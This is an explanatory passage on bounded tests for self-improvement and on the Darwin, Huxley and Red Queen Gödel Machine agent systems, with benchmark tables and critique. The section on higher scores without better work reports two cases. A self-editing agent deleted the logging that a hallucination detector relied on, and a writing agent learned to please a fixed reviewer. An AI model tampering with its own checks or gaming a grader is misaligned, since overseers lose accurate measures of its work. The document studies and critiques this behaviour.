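With the limited score, a search for improvements can be fully reliable. The proof (Theorem 3) uses a searcher that takes a program p and a generator g, which proposes changes to p. The searcher allows g at most E steps per proposal and examines at most B proposals.

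1. Run p for up to T steps to find its limited score.
2. Run g for up to E steps to get the next proposal. If g takes longer, skip that proposal.
3. Run the proposal for up to T steps. If its limited score is higher than p's, return it and stop.
4. Otherwise go back to step 2. After B proposals, return "none".

Every run has a limit, so the searcher always finishes. With T = 1,000, E = 200 and B = 50, it simulates at most 61,000 steps. Anything it returns is an improvement by the limited score. If g produces all of the first B proposals in time and they include an improvement, the searcher finds one.

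The limits can vary. A designer could, for example, give longer programs more time, as long as the searcher can always work out the limit before it starts. According to Moser and colleagues, the impossibility returns only when the score depends on behaviour beyond every limit the test sets in advance.

The program q that contradicts unlimited tests causes no contradiction here. As with the 1,000-step test, q can't finish in time, because its run would have to include the test's simulation of that same run. Its limited score is therefore 0, and the searcher correctly passes it over.

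Moser and colleagues give a slightly different reason, that the searcher's own running time exceeds T. This isn't always true, because the searcher may find an improvement early in the list and stop. It has then returned a correct answer, and a q further down the list can't make that answer wrong.

A quicker way to predict the verdict wouldn't help q either. If q computed in a few steps that the searcher would not return it, and then output 1 within the limit, the searcher's simulation would produce the same output. The searcher would then return q, which would make the prediction false.

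The searcher still misses q, which is a real improvement by the original score. The designer accepts missing such improvements so that the test always finishes.

### Three accepted changes that do harm

With only one input, an accepted change can't lower the true score, because the accepted program does output 1. With several inputs, a gain on one can hide a loss on another. Suppose a program gets a point for each of six inputs, numbered 0 to 5, on which it outputs 1. The measured score counts only outputs that arrive within the time limit, and the true score counts them all. Moser and colleagues' Proposition 2 then gives this series of programs:

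| Program | Outputs 1 at once | Outputs 1 after the limit | Outputs 0 | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p0 | none | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | none | 0 | 6 |
| p1 | 0 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| p2 | 0, 1 | 2, 3 | 4, 5 | 2 | 4 |
| p3 | 0, 1, 2 | none | 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 3 |

Each change speeds up one slow answer and ruins another. The ruined answer had never counted towards the measured score, so the score reflects only the gain and the change passes the test. None of these programs refers to itself or contains anything designed to make the test result misleading.

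The true score can't fall below the measured score, because every answer that counts within the time limit also counts without one. But a single accepted change could still lower the true score from 6 to 1 by speeding up one answer and ruining the other five.

Moser and colleagues suggest using a short limit for each round and occasionally re-testing with a longer one. If the longer limit covers the slow answers, p0 scores 6 and p3 scores 3, and the damage is obvious. The re-test has to include an earlier program, because p3 scores 3 under any limit and re-testing it alone would not show the damage. The designer can return to p0 only if someone has kept a copy.

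A loss can still go undetected if the slow answers take longer than the new limit. Moser and colleagues leave open how fast the true score can fall when the source of the proposals adapts to the schedule of re-tests.

They also extend the searcher to agents that act in an environment instead of answering fixed inputs. The agent must have finitely many possible actions and observations, a fixed number of steps, and a time limit on each decision, and the test must be able to compute all probabilities and rewards as exact fractions. The test then averages over every possible sequence of events. With ten possible observations at each of 20 steps, there could be 10^20 sequences, so builders of real agents test on a sample of tasks instead. Luck then affects the score, so repeating the test may give a different result.

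### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Several working coding agents use tests of this kind when they rewrite the code around their language model. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) let such an agent edit its own Python code and tested the results on programming tasks, whereas Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine would have required a proof.

The agent can change its prompts, its tools and its way of working, including the code it uses to edit itself. It can't change the language model, the benchmark, or the procedure that stores agents and selects which to edit next. The first agent has only two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing and editing whole files. The system then runs 80 rounds of four steps each.

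1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. A high score and few offspring improve an agent's chances, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent analyses the logs of its own test runs and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent adds this feature to its code, which produces a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent and archives it if it runs and can still edit code.

The rule in step 4 only checks, by trial, that the new agent can still do the job of a kernel. It doesn't require a higher score, though the score influences the choice of parents in step 1. In rounds 4 and 56, an agent scored lower than its parent but led to later agents that beat all their predecessors. A test that accepted only immediate improvements would have discarded both.

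Jenny Zhang and colleagues tested the system on two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks from real Python projects, in which an agent must change existing code to solve a stated problem. Polyglot contains smaller tasks in several languages. The system improved on both, and two comparison runs show which parts of it mattered. In one, the first agent made every edit, so the system never used better editing code. In the other, the system kept no archive and always edited the latest agent that could still edit code. *Darwin Gödel Machine* presents these results mainly as graphs, and *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (2026) reprints the figures for the comparison runs.

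| Run | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any edits | 20% | 14% |
| Full system | 50% | 38% |
| First agent makes every edit | 39% | 28% |
| No archive | 23% | 14% |

The full system gained 30 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, and a run in which the first agent made every edit gained 19. Most of the improvement therefore didn't depend on the agents getting better at editing. Removing the archive reduced the gain far more, because one bad edit then affected every later agent.

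The Polyglot column probably overstates the gain. The system used these 50 tasks to choose its best agent, and the highest of many noisy scores is usually partly due to luck. If 80 agents each had a 50 per cent chance of solving each of 60 tasks, the best of them would typically score about 65 per cent. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent, a gain of 16.5 points instead of 24. For SWE-bench Verified, the system reduced this effect by testing its most promising agents on 200 tasks.

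Some of the improvement carried over to another benchmark and another language model. The agent developed on SWE-bench Verified scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, about twice the first agent's score. When Jenny Zhang and colleagues replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19.0 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5 per cent. The edits included features that would be useful to many models, such as tools for viewing selected lines and replacing a particular piece of text, and a routine that makes several attempts and has a language model pick the best.

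Using coding tests to decide which code to keep assumes that an agent that codes better will also be better at editing itself, since self-editing is a coding task. This assumption fails outside programming. *Hyperagents* (2026) reports that the original system scored 0.0 both on reviewing scientific papers and on designing rewards for robots, because the mechanism that generates its editing instructions was written for coding.

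### The Huxley-Gödel Machine

Even within programming, an agent's own score poorly predicts how good its descendants will be. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) compared the two in the family tree of agents that the Darwin system had produced on 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The correlation was 0.29, where 1 would be perfect prediction, or 0.41 if every agent counted equally regardless of how many tests it had taken.

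Their own system can edit the same kinds of code: prompts, tools and control logic. The language models, the benchmark and the search procedure again stay fixed. The main difference is that the system chooses which agent to edit next by the combined results of that agent and all its descendants. Suppose agent A solves 6 of 10 tasks and its descendants solve 8 of 20, while agent B solves 5 of 10 and its descendants 14 of 20. A scores higher on its own, but B and its descendants have solved 19 of 30 tasks, compared with 14 of 30 for A and its descendants, so the system will usually edit B next. It also tests agents one task at a time, so it can stop testing an agent that keeps failing. At the end, it returns an agent with a high score based on enough tests to be credible.

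The family results better predicted the success of later descendants, with a correlation of 0.78, or 0.51 if every agent counted equally. Wang and colleagues then gave three systems the same first agent and a budget of 800 task attempts each: their own, the Darwin system, and an earlier one called SICA.

| System | SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any edits | 24 solved (40.0%) | 20.3% |
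| SICA | 30 solved (50.0%) | 25.4% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 32 solved (53.3%) | 27.1% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 34 solved (56.7%) | 30.5% |

A lead of two tasks out of 60 is weak evidence that one search method is better than another. SICA also ran into repeated errors after 360 attempts on SWE-bench. The difference in processor time is clearer. The Huxley system used 517 hours on SWE-bench, compared with 1,231 for the Darwin system, and 347 hours on Polyglot, compared with 2,385.

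In a larger experiment on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the score rose from 53.2 to 61.4 per cent. Wang and colleagues then tried the final agent on a related benchmark, SWE-bench Lite, leaving out the tasks that also appear in SWE-bench Verified. The score on these unseen tasks rose by less, from 34.8 to 40.1 per cent.

The paper also proves that the system could make the same decisions as the original Gödel machine if it knew exactly how good the best agent descended from each candidate would be. The proof assumes that only the final agent matters, that anyone can repeat a test under the same conditions, and that searching for proofs uses no resources. The real system has only an estimate based on a few hundred tests, so the Gödel machine's guarantee doesn't apply to it.

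### The Red Queen Gödel Machine

Both systems depend on a benchmark that they can't change. For tasks such as writing scientific papers, no benchmark can score the result automatically, so a system needs a judge, which it may also try to improve. Changing the judge brings back the problem of a moving reference point. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) lets the judges change but ties them to a fixed set of examples.

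Each entry in this system's archive contains agents that do tasks, agents that judge the results, and an agent that edits all the agents' code, including its own. The editing agent may also change settings such as the time limit for commands. The language models, the example sets, the search procedure, and the software that runs the tests and records the scores stay fixed.

Judges can take over only at certain checkpoints.

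1. Between checkpoints, one judge scores all the work, and no edit can affect it.
2. Meanwhile, the system tests possible replacements on examples with known answers, such as papers that human reviewers accepted or rejected.
3. At the checkpoint, the judge with the best record takes over. In a tie, the old one stays.
4. If the judge changes, the system deletes every score that depended on the old one.

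Step 4 prevents the system from comparing scores given under different standards. Step 3 limits how much less accurate a new judge can be on the fixed examples. If the system's estimate of each judge's accuracy on these examples is within 3 percentage points of the real figure, the new judge can be at most 6 points less accurate than the old one. But a judge could do well on the fixed examples and still be easily misled by the kind of paper that the writing agent produces.

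The editing agent never sees the tasks that determine the final score, so the reported gains are easier to trust than scores on tasks the search has used. The comparison system used the Huxley search with judges that never changed. On 28 held-back tasks from DeepSWE, a newer programming benchmark, the Red Queen system's best agent solved 23 and the comparison system's best agent solved 21. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the language model behind both agents, solved an average of 68.8 per cent, or about 19 tasks, with the simple code from which both searches started. On 166 Polyglot tasks, the Red Queen agent solved 119 and the comparison agent solved 116. Differences of two and three tasks don't establish that changing the judges helps with programming.

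### Higher scores without better work

Some agents have raised their scores without doing the task better. In a side experiment, Jenny Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin system to reduce how often language models report using a tool that they never ran. A detector looked for special markers in the agent's logs. One agent got a perfect score by removing the code that logged these markers, so the detector found nothing even though the language model could still invent tool results.

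This agent could interfere with its test because the detector relied on logs that the agent's own code produced. A designer therefore has to protect both the detector's code and the information it receives, for example by having separate software record each use of a tool.

Iacob and colleagues found a subtler case when they ran their system with a reviewer that never changed. The reviewer eventually accepted all 75 of the writing agent's validation papers, although it agreed with human decisions on only 78 per cent of the fixed examples. The writing agent had learned to satisfy this reviewer, so its score no longer separated better papers from worse ones.

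Changing the reviewer helped with this, but it didn't show that the papers were good. Four automatic reviewers each judged 100 papers by the comparison system's writing agent, and accepted 1, 12, 64 and 10 per cent of them. The same reviewers accepted 5, 40, 86 and 31 per cent of the papers by the best Red Queen writer. All four accepted more of the Red Queen writer's papers, but their rates differed so widely that none can be taken as a measure of quality. No human reviewer read any of the papers.

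To make reviewers stricter, the system rewards each new reviewer for rejecting papers that its predecessor accepted. This treats all of those papers as bad, although nobody has checked them. The resulting reviewer accepted roughly 30 per cent of both the human papers and the writing agents' papers. It agreed with human decisions on 80 per cent of unseen papers, compared with 84 per cent for an earlier reviewer.

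A grader that evolved alongside an agent can also bias a comparison. On proofs of olympiad mathematics problems, three automatic graders gave the Red Queen agent an average of 4.33 out of 7 and a system designed by people 4.07. One of the graders had evolved with the Red Queen agent. Without that grader, the Red Queen agent averaged 4.03 and the system designed by people 4.08.

SWE-bench Verified, on which the Darwin and Huxley results depend, has turned out to be unreliable too. In an audit published in February 2026, OpenAI examined 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent had tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's tasks in training. The Decoder covered the audit in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. In September 2026 the research organisation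 Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

These faults don't account for the whole gain. The language model was the same before and after the edits, so the first agent also had access to anything the model had memorized in training. However, better tools might help a model use a memorized solution, and edits might adapt an agent to the quirks of faulty tests. The gains on Polyglot and on other tasks are therefore better evidence that the edits were useful.

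### Why these results do not test the theorems

The experiments show that a limited test can identify useful code, at least when a language model proposes the changes and the system keeps earlier versions. Keeping earlier versions also reduces the harm from accepting bad code. In the theory, accepting q means replacing p, so a bad q can prevent further improvement. In the Darwin system, a bad agent takes up one round and perhaps some later rounds spent on its offspring, but its parent remains available.

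None of this contradicts Theorem 1, which rules out only a test that judges every possible change correctly. The Darwin system tried 80 changes in each run, and nothing would have led the language model that wrote them to construct the program q. The failures don't confirm the theorem either, since the agent that removed the markers could alter the evidence and didn't need to predict any verdict.

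Theorem 3 doesn't cover these systems either. Its searcher runs every proposal in full and gets the same result each time. The working systems test most agents on only a sample of tasks and rely on models whose answers vary. They also keep many agents that score lower than their parents, so a stored agent has not necessarily passed a test for improvement.

Proposition 2 is the easiest result to examine experimentally, by re-testing early and late agents with more time. Iacob and colleagues did something similar. They ran their search with GPT-6 Astra at low effort, a setting in which the model reasons only briefly, and later tested the agents at high effort. At low effort, the comparison system's agent scored 6 points higher than the model with its original simple code, but at high effort it scored 82.1 per cent and the original code 83.0. The Red Queen agent's lead over the original code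 shrank from 13 points to less than 3. Most of the advantage measured at low effort disappeared at high effort, though with only 28 tasks, this doesn't show that the edits did any harm.
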